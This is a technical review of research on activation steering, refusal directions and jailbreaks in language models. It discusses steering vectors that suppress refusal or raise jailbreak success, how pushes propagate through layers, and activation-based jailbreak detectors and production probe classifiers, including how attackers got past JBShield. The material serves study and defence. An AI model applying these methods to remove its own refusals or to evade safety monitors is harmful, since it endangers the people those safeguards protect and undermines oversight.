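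The drop in actual refusals is better evidence that the vectors failed, though the classifier was crude. It counted 12 per cent of Mistral 7B's normal responses as refusals, while a language model acting as judge counted 52 per cent. A wrong sign doesn't fully explain the drop. When the team reversed the vector in one Qwen test, the refusal rate was 68 per cent, still below the normal 78. Since neither sign strengthened refusal, the vector probably disrupted the model's computation as well.

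A vector may also fail because it combines several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues computed an "unsafe" vector from unsafe and safe responses and used a sparse autoencoder to find out what it contained. This is a small network that rebuilds each difference between activations from a limited set of recurring components:

v ≈ f₁w₁ + … + f₁₆w₁₆, with every f at least 0 and about four of them above 0

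Some of the components made the models write about cyberattacks or explosives. Others made them call a request illegal or leave out the details it asked for. The "unsafe" vector therefore also contained rejection, perhaps because texts about dangerous subjects often describe them as illegal.

The researchers suggest that these parts cancel each other out. In three of four combinations of model and layer, adding the whole vector left the score for harmful compliance, which runs from 0 to 1, at or below its normal level. Removing a rejection component raised these three scores to only 0.046, 0.084 and 0.008. The largest increase, from 0.057 to 0.352, occurred in the fourth combination, where the whole vector already had some effect. Cancellation therefore occurs in some cases but explains little of the failure in the other three.

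Parts of Chia and Pan's vector might also reduce compliance, which is another possible reason only nine of 99 prompts passed their test.

### Pushes no larger than real prompts produce

A steering vector can reliably produce the intended response without putting the model into the state that real prompts would produce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first built a case where steering did change the state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. The position included a hidden bit, a value of 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves.

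The team then changed the activation at one of the written tokens so that it represented the opposite bit, but left the token unchanged. If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the altered position. It did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for the same kind of change in random directions. When the team also changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which could not have happened if the altered activation only pushed the model towards one particular answer.

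They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector that represents a task. One of them made Llama translate English words into Spanish, and another made Qwen put verbs into the past tense. In both cases the prompt contained examples with their answers shuffled, which left the task unclear. To find out how large a push would be natural, the team measured the distance d between the activations for shuffled and correct examples. They then rescaled the vector to that length:

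h' = h + d v / ‖v‖

The table gives each intervention's effect as a percentage of the effect of inserting the activations for correct examples at that layer and every later one.

| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the effective vector, as a multiple of the typical natural change | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
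| Effect of inserting the real activation at that layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The natural-length test is fair for any claim about states. If a state is a pattern of activations that real prompts produce, a vector no longer than the distance between real activations should be enough to reach it. A vector that works only at 26 or 77 times that length moves the activation far from both its starting point and its destination. It may still be useful for controlling the model, but its success is not evidence that the model has entered the state that real prompts produce.

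Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often this happens. The real activation had almost no effect either. The models may therefore have stored the task at other tokens, or worked it out only in later layers. These were also word tasks, so the results may not apply to refusal.

The refusal direction does better on this test. Arditi and colleagues added r at its original length, which is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, so the push had a natural size at the token where they measured it. But they added it at every token, including those where harmful prompts may produce a smaller difference or none, so the total disturbance could still be unnatural. Removing the component may also be unnatural, because it sets the component to zero, and the average for harmless prompts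 may not be zero.

Chia and Pan don't report how strongly they pushed, so the test can't be applied to their vector. Their probe does suggest how much a push within the natural range could achieve. Along its axis, the safe and jailbroken averages are about one standard deviation apart. If the groups are equally large and bell-shaped, an activation at the safe average has about a 38 per cent chance of belonging to the jailbroken group, compared with 62 per cent at the jailbroken average. Moving activations from the safe average to the jailbroken one would therefore raise the rate of jailbroken responses by only about 24 percentage points, even if this axis fully controlled the outcome. A much larger increase would suggest that the push had gone beyond anything the prompts in their collection produce.

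### Safety effects of unrelated vectors

Vectors for other traits can change how often a model refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The vectors come from pairs of prompts that differ only in the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Depending on the trait and the model, they raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Even without a jailbreak, the self-awareness vector raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 14B answered from 4 to 42 per cent.

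The names of the traits are a poor guide to these effects. A vector for cooperating with other AI systems made jailbreaks less successful, and so did one for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was much more informative. For each vector, the team measured how quickly jailbreak success changed with steering strength and fitted a straight line:

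change in success per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

In five of the six models, the cosine explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation between vectors. In Qwen2.5 14B, γ₁ was about −181, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise the success rate by about 18 percentage points per unit of strength. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship.

These figures are for the type of attack with the clearest effect, and they rest on few vectors, about nine per model judging by the p-value for the smallest model. Li and colleagues also found steeper lines in larger models and concluded that larger models are more sensitive. But γ₁ also depends on the length of the vectors, so longer vectors in larger models would give the same pattern.

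The cosine predicts the effect, but when the team removed the component along r from the vectors, the changes in jailbreak success shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent on average in the five larger models. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers restore the missing component. Both explanations fit the evidence that refusal does not depend on a single direction everywhere in the network.

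This makes Chia and Pan's shuffled vector an even weaker control. A shuffled vector usually has a cosine of only about 0.01 to 0.02 with the refusal direction, positive or negative. At the slope for Qwen2.5 14B, that would change jailbreak success by about 2 to 4 percentage points per unit of strength. Their own vector could have a much larger negative cosine and produce jailbreaks for that reason alone, as the self-awareness vector does. A better control would be a vector for an unrelated trait, with the same length as theirs and a similar cosine with the refusal direction. If it produced as many jailbreaks, we wouldn't need to assume a jailbreak state to explain their result.

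## How far a perturbation travels through the layers

Most steering experiments add a vector at one layer and look at the response. To tell whether the model has moved into another state or only carried the vector along, researchers have to examine the layers in between. Chia and Pan did this with t-SNE plots, which can't show whether the shift grew, shrank or changed direction. Other researchers have tracked perturbations with better measurements, though mostly in tasks unrelated to jailbreaks.

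### Layers, tokens and behaviours

A "localised" intervention could be one that affects only one layer, one token position or one behaviour. A push in the residual stream can't be confined to one layer unless that layer is the last. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the push's effect on the output scores into the vector itself, which skip connections carry to the end, and a remainder R(α), which arises because later blocks receive a changed input.

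Attention then spreads the push to other tokens. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a query vector q, computed at the current token, with a key vector k, computed at the earlier one. If a push changes q by a and k by b, the score becomes

(q + a) · (k + b) = q · k + a · k + q · b + a · b

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering that changes only the queries, so only the term a · k appears. A push in the residual stream can produce all three extra terms, and it also changes the information the heads copy and the output of the feed-forward blocks. A push at one token can therefore reach any later token through the layers above. It can't reach earlier tokens, or lower layers in the same pass. But if it changes the word the model produces, that word becomes part of the input to the next pass and affects every layer from then on.

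Many experiments apply the push at more than one token. For example, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds emotion vectors at three layers and at every position, and again for each generated token.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether steering affects only the intended behaviour. He steered Gemma 2 2B towards particular answers and measured how much its predictions changed on 50 unrelated prompts. He used KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and rises as they differ. Across 27 concepts, longer vectors changed the unrelated predictions more, almost regardless of the concept they represented (rank correlation 0.96).

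### One layer's response to a small push

Let δ be the displacement, which is the pushed activation minus the unpushed one for the same text. If δ is small, the first-order rule gives its value one layer later:

δ′ ≈ (I + J) δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection, and J is the Jacobian of F, the part the layer adds.

To see what a layer does to the displacement, we can split Jδ into a part along δ, equal to aδ, and a part at right angles to it, with length b‖δ‖. The displacement's length changes by a factor of

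√((1 + a)² + b²)

and it turns by the angle whose tangent is b/(1 + a). A positive a makes the displacement grow, and an a between −1 and 0 cancels some of it. With a = −0.1 and b = 0.3, it becomes 5 per cent shorter and turns by 18 degrees.

The displacement can turn away from the injected vector without any layer cancelling part of that vector. If each of 20 layers adds a component 0.3 times as long as the current displacement, at right angles to the injected vector and all earlier additions, the displacement ends up 2.4 times its original length and 65 degrees from the injected vector, but still contains that vector at full length.

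J also depends on the prompt. Llama and many other models use a gated feed-forward block, which computes two vectors from its input, g = W_g h and u = W_u h, and multiplies φ(g) by u entry by entry. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive its first-order response to a push:

W_d [(φ′(g) ⊙ u) ⊙ W_g δ + φ(g) ⊙ W_u δ]

where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, φ′ is the slope of φ, and W_d converts the result back into a residual-stream vector. If φ(g) and φ′(g) are both near zero for some unit, that unit passes on almost none of the push. Different prompts open different gates, so the same vector gets a different response.

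*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares layer Jacobians across texts and finds that a few directions dominate each one, and that these directions partly coincide from text to text. In one comparison, their alignment reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in between. A push along the shared directions should produce a strong response in many prompts, while a random push overlaps little with them. This would fit the contrast between Chia and Pan's targeted and shuffled vectors.

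The first-order rule fails for larger pushes. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts, for example by deleting or replacing words, and recorded the resulting displacement of the last token's activation. They then added part or all of this displacement to the activation for the undamaged prompt. The first-order rule predicted the change in the correct answer's score well when they added a quarter of the displacement, but not when they added all of it. With the full displacement, the rule's error was about four to eight times as large for prompts the model went on to answer wrongly as for those it answered correctly.

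Garg and Beck attribute this difference to curvature. But simple curvature makes the error grow with the square of the fraction in both groups, so the ratio between the groups should stay the same. In one of their comparisons, the ratio rose from about two to about four, so something more abrupt must contribute. A threshold would have this effect, but so would other strongly nonlinear responses.

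### Why an unchanged push can fade

The residual vector usually grows longer from layer to layer, so a displacement that stays the same shrinks relative to it. A displacement of length 3 is 30 per cent of a residual vector of length 10 but only 5 per cent of one of length 60, even if no layer has removed any of it.

The relative size matters because of normalisation. Apart from the learned weights, a small displacement changes a block's normalised input by

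(√D / ‖h‖) (δ − (ĥ · δ) ĥ)

where D is the number of dimensions and ĥ is h rescaled to length 1. The part of δ along h disappears, since rescaling undoes it, and the rest shrinks in proportion to the length of h. If δ is at right angles to h, the displacement in the example turns the first vector by 17 degrees and the second by only 3. Later blocks therefore receive a weaker signal from the same push.

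The growth itself follows from the addition:

‖h + F‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · F + ‖F‖²

Adding a layer's output F to the existing vector h makes the vector longer unless F points sufficiently against h. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that growth is especially strong when F points partly along h, and that this growth makes the vector harder for later layers to change. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a hundredfold increase, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. It attributes these values to Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers, so they may belong to another model.

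The same growth limits how quickly the layers could undo a push. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays small until the last few layers. Suppose a layer adds a vector 2 per cent as long as the residual stream, with or without the push. The push can then change what that layer adds by at most 4 per cent of the stream's length, so removing a displacement of 30 per cent would take at least eight such layers. Large corrections are therefore more likely in the first half of that model or in its last few layers.

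### Five ways to follow a push

Each of the usual measurements is incomplete. In the table, v is the injected vector and m is the difference in means between safe and jailbroken activations at the given layer.

| Measurement | Calculation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length | ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖ | It falls when h grows, even if δ stays the same |
| Cosine with the injected vector | cos(δ, v) | It falls when layers add new parts, even if v remains |
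| Cosine with the local separating direction | cos(δ, m) | It misses effects in other directions |
| Probe reading | probe(h + δ) − probe(h) | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Change in the output | KL divergence or difference in probabilities | Different paths through the layers can end in the same output |

A researcher can address the first two problems by also reporting the absolute length of δ and its component along v. Together, these show whether the layers have removed the push or only added to it.

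### Pushes that turn and grow

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and vectors at many layers produced similar gains. To test whether an early vector turns into the one that works at a later layer, they compared the displacement it caused at the later layer with the vector trained there. The two became nearly orthogonal soon after the layer where the early vector was added.

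They also measured the cosine between each token's displacement and the average displacement over all tokens. At the injection layer it is 1, because every token receives the same vector. In Qwen it was at least 0.8 one layer later, then declined but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the end. At 0.3, the part of the displacement specific to a token is about three times as long as the part common to all tokens. The skip connection would produce a lasting common direction anyway, because it carries the injected vector forward, and some of that vector must remain in the common part unless later layers have cancelled it.

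At the end of Qwen, the average displacements from all injection layers except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75, so pushes that started in different directions ended up in similar ones. The shared training goal is a simpler explanation for this than convergence to an attractor. The team trained every vector to raise scores on the same kind of problem, which probably requires making the same words more likely. Vectors without a common training goal would be a better test for an attractor.

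The team tested how much the final block's response matters by adding the vector at different points in and after that block. In Qwen, when they added the vector trained for the second-to-last layer after the final block, so that it reached the output unprocessed by the block, it lost much of its advantage over the last layer's own vector. When they added it between the attention and feed-forward blocks, it kept more than half of its full gain in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama. The feed-forward block's response therefore contributed a good deal to the effect. The last layer's own vector worked more crudely, in Qwen mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word. Adding that word to the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's gain.

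A jailbreak vector could change the response while pointing away from the local difference between safe and jailbroken activations. Chia and Pan could have checked this without a t-SNE plot by measuring the cosine between the vector and that difference in later layers.

Some pushes also grow faster than the residual stream. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between steered and unsteered last-token activations rose from about 12 degrees at the steering layer to over 40 at the final one. If the displacement is at right angles to the activation, it grew from about 21 to at least 84 per cent of the activation's length. These vectors were also trained, so they may affect later layers more than most vectors do.

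### Sensitivity and the success of steering

Billa proposes a number that shows how much the rest of the network amplifies a small random push at a given layer. It is the average over ten random directions ε of

‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α, with α = 0.01 ‖h‖

where f runs the model from that layer to its output scores and each ε has length 1. He calls this perturbation sensitivity, λ. On arithmetic questions in Gemma 2 2B, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at the last layer. Steering worked better where λ was lower. Over five tasks and all 26 layers, the rank correlation between λ and the steering effect was −0.71.

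Billa interprets a high λ as instability that makes the effect of steering unpredictable. But depth could explain much of the correlation. Because the formula divides by α, λ measures the change in scores per unit of length, and one unit is a larger share of a short early activation than of a long late one. λ would therefore tend to fall with depth even if pushes of the same relative size had the same effect at every layer. The steering effect, meanwhile, increased with depth. Billa accounted for depth when testing his main predictor, but reports only raw correlations for λ.

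That main predictor uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. Billa measured how often the resulting top word was the correct answer. A concept's best accuracy across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its strongest steering effect, depending on the model. Ordinary probes were much less useful for choosing a layer, because they separated the answers with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including early ones where steering did nothing.

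In one demonstration, Billa pushed Gemma from "London" towards "Paris". With a push at layer 22, the model's text placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris, but with a push at layer 13, the completions were identical to those without steering. The skip connection carries a push at layer 13 to later layers, but that wasn't enough to change the output here. Either later layers cancelled the push, or it reached the end too weak or too poorly aligned to change the words. The demonstration used facts with one-word answers, and refusal may depend on depth differently.

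### Pushes that later layers undo

The clearest example of a model correcting an early perturbation comes from diffusion language models. These models start with a response in which every token is hidden and reveal the tokens over several steps, and each position can attend to all the others. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari et al., 2026) examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Neither receives a signal for how far the process has advanced, but probes could estimate the proportion of revealed tokens from the activations.

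The team averaged activations at 100 stages of the process and used the difference between two averages as a steering vector, meant to make one stage look like another. They added these vectors at layer 6 of 32 in LLaDA and followed the probe's estimate through the remaining layers. By the final blocks, the estimate nearly matched the one from the undisturbed run, but pushes towards extreme stages, such as a fully revealed text, left a lasting difference.

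Perturbations in the late layers changed the output. At layer 29, moving the estimate towards a later stage made LLaDA more confident, and moving it towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random vectors of the same length produced no consistent trend and about half as much KL divergence as the targeted vectors. In shallow layers, the targeted vectors had hardly more effect than random ones.

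The probe's estimate probably returns because later layers recompute it, not because of an attractor. The hidden tokens are still in the input, so later layers can estimate their proportion again, and Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model does this several times. The final estimate then depends on the text, not on where the push left the activation. The text may also have determined where Fernando and Guitchounts's teleported activations ended up.

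The measurement may also make the correction look more complete than it was. At each layer, the team averaged the change in the probe's estimate over all tokens before taking the absolute value, so increases at some tokens could cancel decreases at others. The probe could also miss a displacement that had shifted into directions it doesn't measure. The lasting effect of extreme pushes may indicate a threshold, but it could also occur if the layers remove a fixed share of every push, since a larger push would then leave more behind.

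Pushing an activation away from refusal leaves the harmful request in the prompt. Later layers might therefore detect the request again and restore the refusal, particularly after an early push at a single token. This would help defenders, but it would not mean that refusal has its own basin of attraction.

Garg and Beck ran damaged prompts and replaced the activations at chosen positions with those from the undamaged versions. In a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, replacing activations at the damaged positions had about 20 times as much effect at layer 0 as replacing them elsewhere. By layers 3 and 4, replacing them at the undamaged positions had more effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect was at the last position. The pattern was similar in pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters. A researcher who watched only the damaged positions would therefore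 see the disturbance seem to become harmless when its effect had moved to other tokens.

### Self-repair after a removal

The longest-studied cases of correction come from experiments that remove part of a model. Removing a component with output o is also a push, with δ = −o. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed single attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Most removals affected only a few later layers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 per cent of such self-repair in one GPT-2 Small circuit to two attention heads that normally lower the score of the word the model is about to predict. When the heads supporting that word are removed, these two lower its score less.

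Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. It was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss. They attributed perhaps 30 per cent of it to the final normalisation, which needs no response from any other component. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and ΔD is the change in the component's direct contribution, the score of the correct word changes by

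(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔD

Suppose the score is 10, the component contributed 0.5, and removing it shortens the final vector so that S/S′ is 1.02. Normalisation then scales the remaining 9.5 up to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a drop almost 40 per cent smaller.

It remained unclear whether the other components switch on when something is removed or respond in proportion to the loss. This matters for attractors because a switch would imply a threshold. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for dormant backups, components whose removal has little effect until the main ones are gone. The name suggests a switch. The paper's ranking of these components agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 test cases.

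Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a proportional response. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its dose λ, which here has nothing to do with Billa's sensitivity. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within that range, a later component's contribution E to the correct answer followed a straight line:

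E(λ) = c + γλ

where c is the component's contribution at dose 0. A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, because it works against the signal even when nothing is missing. In Gemma 2 9B, one such neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the team weakened the signal and then reversed it.

Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at intermediate doses, where the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. All 81 components were obviously connected to words for true or false, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other components.

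A component that responds linearly to the signal could also behave like a dormant backup. If c is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes nothing at the normal dose and 2 when the signal is neutral. Someone who compared only these two points would conclude that it had switched on. The same may apply to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which removed ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL and measured a repair of 0.97 in the answer's score. It attributes 0.51 of this to components that began to contribute more, and counts weaker suppression and normalisation separately. If a counterweight's contribution rises linearly from negative to positive, the same linear response accounts for both the weaker suppression and the added support.

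Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the experiments differ a good deal, and changing one or two neurons within their natural range probably alters the length of the final vector less than replacing an attention head's whole output.

Proportional counterweights would make a model less sensitive to pushes without giving it separate states. They would remove the same share of a large push as of a small one, at least within the natural range, so there would be no barrier to cross. Cheng and colleagues found one attention head that worked against refusal steering, but they didn't vary the steering strength to test whether the head's response was proportional.

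### Correcting the push at every layer

If later layers turn, weaken or distort a push, a single addition may not take the activation where the researcher wants it. Feedback control measures the remaining error at each layer and adjusts the next push to correct it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat each layer as a time step. Their error e(k) is the average activation at layer k for texts with the desired property minus the average for the texts they want to change. They show that several common steering methods amount to a push proportional to the current error.

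A proportional push leaves an error behind if the layers keep disturbing the activation. Suppose each layer moves the activation one unit away from the target, and the controller removes half of the error it measures. The error settles at two units, because half of two is exactly the unit that the next layer adds. A stronger controller leaves a smaller error but is more likely to overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a standard controller from engineering with two further terms:

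u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i Σ e(j) + K_d (e(k) − e(k−1))

The sum runs over the layers so far and keeps growing while any error remains, so it can eventually offset a constant disturbance completely. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot.

The tests used an untrained Llama-style network with 150 layers and Qwen2.5 3B. With the proportional term alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the sum brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the third term made the overshoot smaller. But the plots show only the part of the error that still points in its original direction. Since displacements change direction as they pass through the network, this part can reach zero while errors in other directions remain. The controller also works with averages over example texts, so it doesn't correct errors specific to one prompt.

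*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* uses the layers' Jacobians to predict, to first order, how a push will travel through the layers. Its controller uses these predictions to balance the distance from the target against the size of the pushes. Because the predictions are approximate, the paper also measures how their errors accumulate over the layers.

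Both controllers pull activations towards a chosen target, as Chytas and Singh's steering term does, so a test for natural attractors has to be run without them.

### Pass-through, damping and attractors

Testing pushes of different strengths would distinguish the possibilities better than following one push through the layers. The table shows how far a number remains from its undisturbed value after ten layers. In the second column, every layer passes the push on unchanged. In the third, every layer removes 10 per cent of it, as proportional counterweights might. In the last, the number starts at −1 and follows the rule with attractors at −1 and +1, in which x becomes x + 0.3(x − x³).

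| Initial push | Pass-through | Proportional damping | Two attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 1.98 |
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 2.00 |

With two attractors, pushes that land on the same side of the barrier end up at almost the same distance, whatever their original size. If the layers instead pass the push through or damp it, doubling the push always doubles the final distance. In a real model, the jump in final distance at the barrier would be less sharp, and a researcher would have to measure absolute distances.

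Very small pushes can't reveal a barrier, because near an attractor the remaining distance is also proportional to the push. For example, the tiny disturbances that Jaca and colleagues followed couldn't have revealed a second attractor further away. Very large pushes can make activations appear to converge even in a model with no attractors. If αv is much longer than the original activations, normalisation turns the activations for all prompts into nearly the same vector.

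For jailbreaks, the useful range lies between the averages for failed and successful attempts. However, none of the studies described here tracks how pushes of different strengths within that range travel through the layers.

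## Detecting and countering jailbreaks from activations

A defence can work even if jailbreak states don't strictly exist, because a reliable difference between activations might be enough to detect and counter jailbreaks. Chia and Pan's probe was too inaccurate for this, and they don't report trying to correct the activations, but other researchers have since built and tested both detectors and corrections.

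### From two scores to an outlier test

*JBShield* (2025) describes a defence that checks an activation for harm and for signs of a jailbreak. One direction, v₁, separates harmful from harmless prompts. A second, v₂, separates one type of jailbreak from the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. As Derya and Sunar explain, the defence flags a prompt only if

cos(h − μ₀, v₁) ≥ T₁ and cos(h − μ₁, v₂) ≥ T₂

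Here h is the last-token activation, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts, and T₁ and T₂ are thresholds. Each score has its own layer. The defence can also correct the activations. It adds a multiple of v₁ to make the harm more prominent and subtracts a multiple of v₂, much as Ball and colleagues subtracted their jailbreak vectors. Both corrections seem to help, since the average attack success rate rose to 12 per cent without the first and 13 per cent without the second.

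The design fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most successful jailbreaks leave the request recognisable as harmful. However, it needs about 30 examples of each type of jailbreak, and the defender has to know which type to expect, because the second layer and direction depend on the type. *JBShield* reports strong results against attackers who adapt to the defence, but Derya and Sunar found in 2026 that such attackers could get past it.

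They then built a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers per prompt, which they call a fingerprint. The detector compares this fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts and flags the prompt if its fingerprint is unlike both groups. Chytas and Singh's guardrail instead blocks activations that are close to a stored example.

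Ordinary distance would be a poor measure here, because some of the 15 numbers vary more than others and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes both into account:

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f is the fingerprint, μ the average of a group and Σ the group's covariance matrix. With a single number, d is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose a group has two uncorrelated numbers with an average of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 6. The detector computes the distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and uses the smaller one as its score.

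The median score was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts, and 7.1 for 164 jailbreak prompts of the kind that had defeated JBShield. Even typical members of a group score well above zero, because small deviations in 15 numbers add up. The AUROC was 0.99. With a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the non-jailbreak prompts, the detector caught all 164 jailbreaks, and with one that flags 1 per cent, it caught 81 per cent of them. The 81 per cent figure is imprecise because 1 per cent of the test's 200 non-jailbreak prompts is only two prompts.

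The fingerprints of these jailbreaks lie outside both the harmless and harmful groups. They should lie near the harmless group if the jailbreaks had moved harmful requests into the state that harmless requests produce. Most of their cosines were close to zero, between the harmless and harmful profiles, and at the last layer they moved towards the harmful one. A point between two compact groups can be far from both; if the groups are ten standard deviations apart, the midpoint is five from each. The attack may therefore have weakened the refusal signal without giving the prompt the profile of a harmless request, which is hard to reconcile with a move from one familiar state to another.

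The jailbreaks might still have a third state of their own. An outlier score can't confirm or rule this out, because it measures how far a prompt is from the known groups, not whether the outliers cluster together or return after a push. The attack also targets the refusal signal directly, so an unusual signal may result from this particular method.

More fluent jailbreaks have fingerprints closer to those of ordinary prompts. The detector caught 72 per cent of AutoDAN prompts and 58 per cent of PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 97 and 77 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts of each type, but many PAIR prompts clearly had fingerprints within the normal range. Derya and Sunar say PAIR prompts are inherently close to harmless ones. Their results suggest that jailbreaks follow at least two patterns, one outside the familiar groups and one close to the harmless group.

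The detector also caught every prompt in five other families, including requests in Zulu and in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. But its harmless examples were ordinary English instructions, so the reported false-alarm rate doesn't measure how often it would flag a harmless question in Zulu, which might look just as unusual. All these results come from one model, Llama 3 8B.

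### Most alarms are false when jailbreaks are rare

When jailbreaks are rare, a detector that performs well in a balanced test can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95 per cent of jailbreaks but also flags 1 per cent of all other requests. In a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 9,999 other requests. Only about 1 per cent of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

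In general, the share of correct alarms is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the proportion of jailbreaks among all requests, D the share of jailbreaks that the detector catches and F the share of other requests that it flags. Raising D from 95 to 100 per cent hardly helps, since the share of correct alarms only goes from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Lowering F to 0.01 per cent raises it to 49 per cent. The AUROC doesn't show this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much traffic.

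Such low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that F is below 0.01 per cent, a researcher needs about 30,000 ordinary requests with no false alarms. Derya and Sunar's 200 prompts are enough for a first comparison of detectors, but too few to estimate how a detector would perform in a public service.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. Flagging 1 per cent of traffic would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user, but may be reasonable if an alarm only triggers a closer check.

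### Probes in production

Anthropic uses this approach in the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model writes, a linear probe monitors every exchange for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second language model also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

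The researchers ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the system would flag 500 of every million requests at this rate, and at most 100 of those flags could be correct.

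*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an earlier version increased refusals by 0.38 per cent on a sample of Claude.ai conversations. The newer paper's comparison shows a smaller improvement, with the flag rate falling from 0.073 per cent for its version of the older design to 0.05 per cent. Two intermediate designs without probes flagged even less, 0.036 and 0.038 per cent. The probe's clearest advantage is that it adds little computation, because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. The complete system needs 3.5 per cent of the older design's computation, and about a fortieth of that needed by the most computationally demanding design.

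It is less certain that the system is harder to break. People hired to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. A serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

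Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to recognise harmful exchanges whether or not a jailbreak had altered the model's usual behaviour, so it doesn't depend on a jailbreak state. It works best with activations from all layers, and attacks got through more often when the team used fewer layers. During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusual token couldn't make a whole exchange look harmful.

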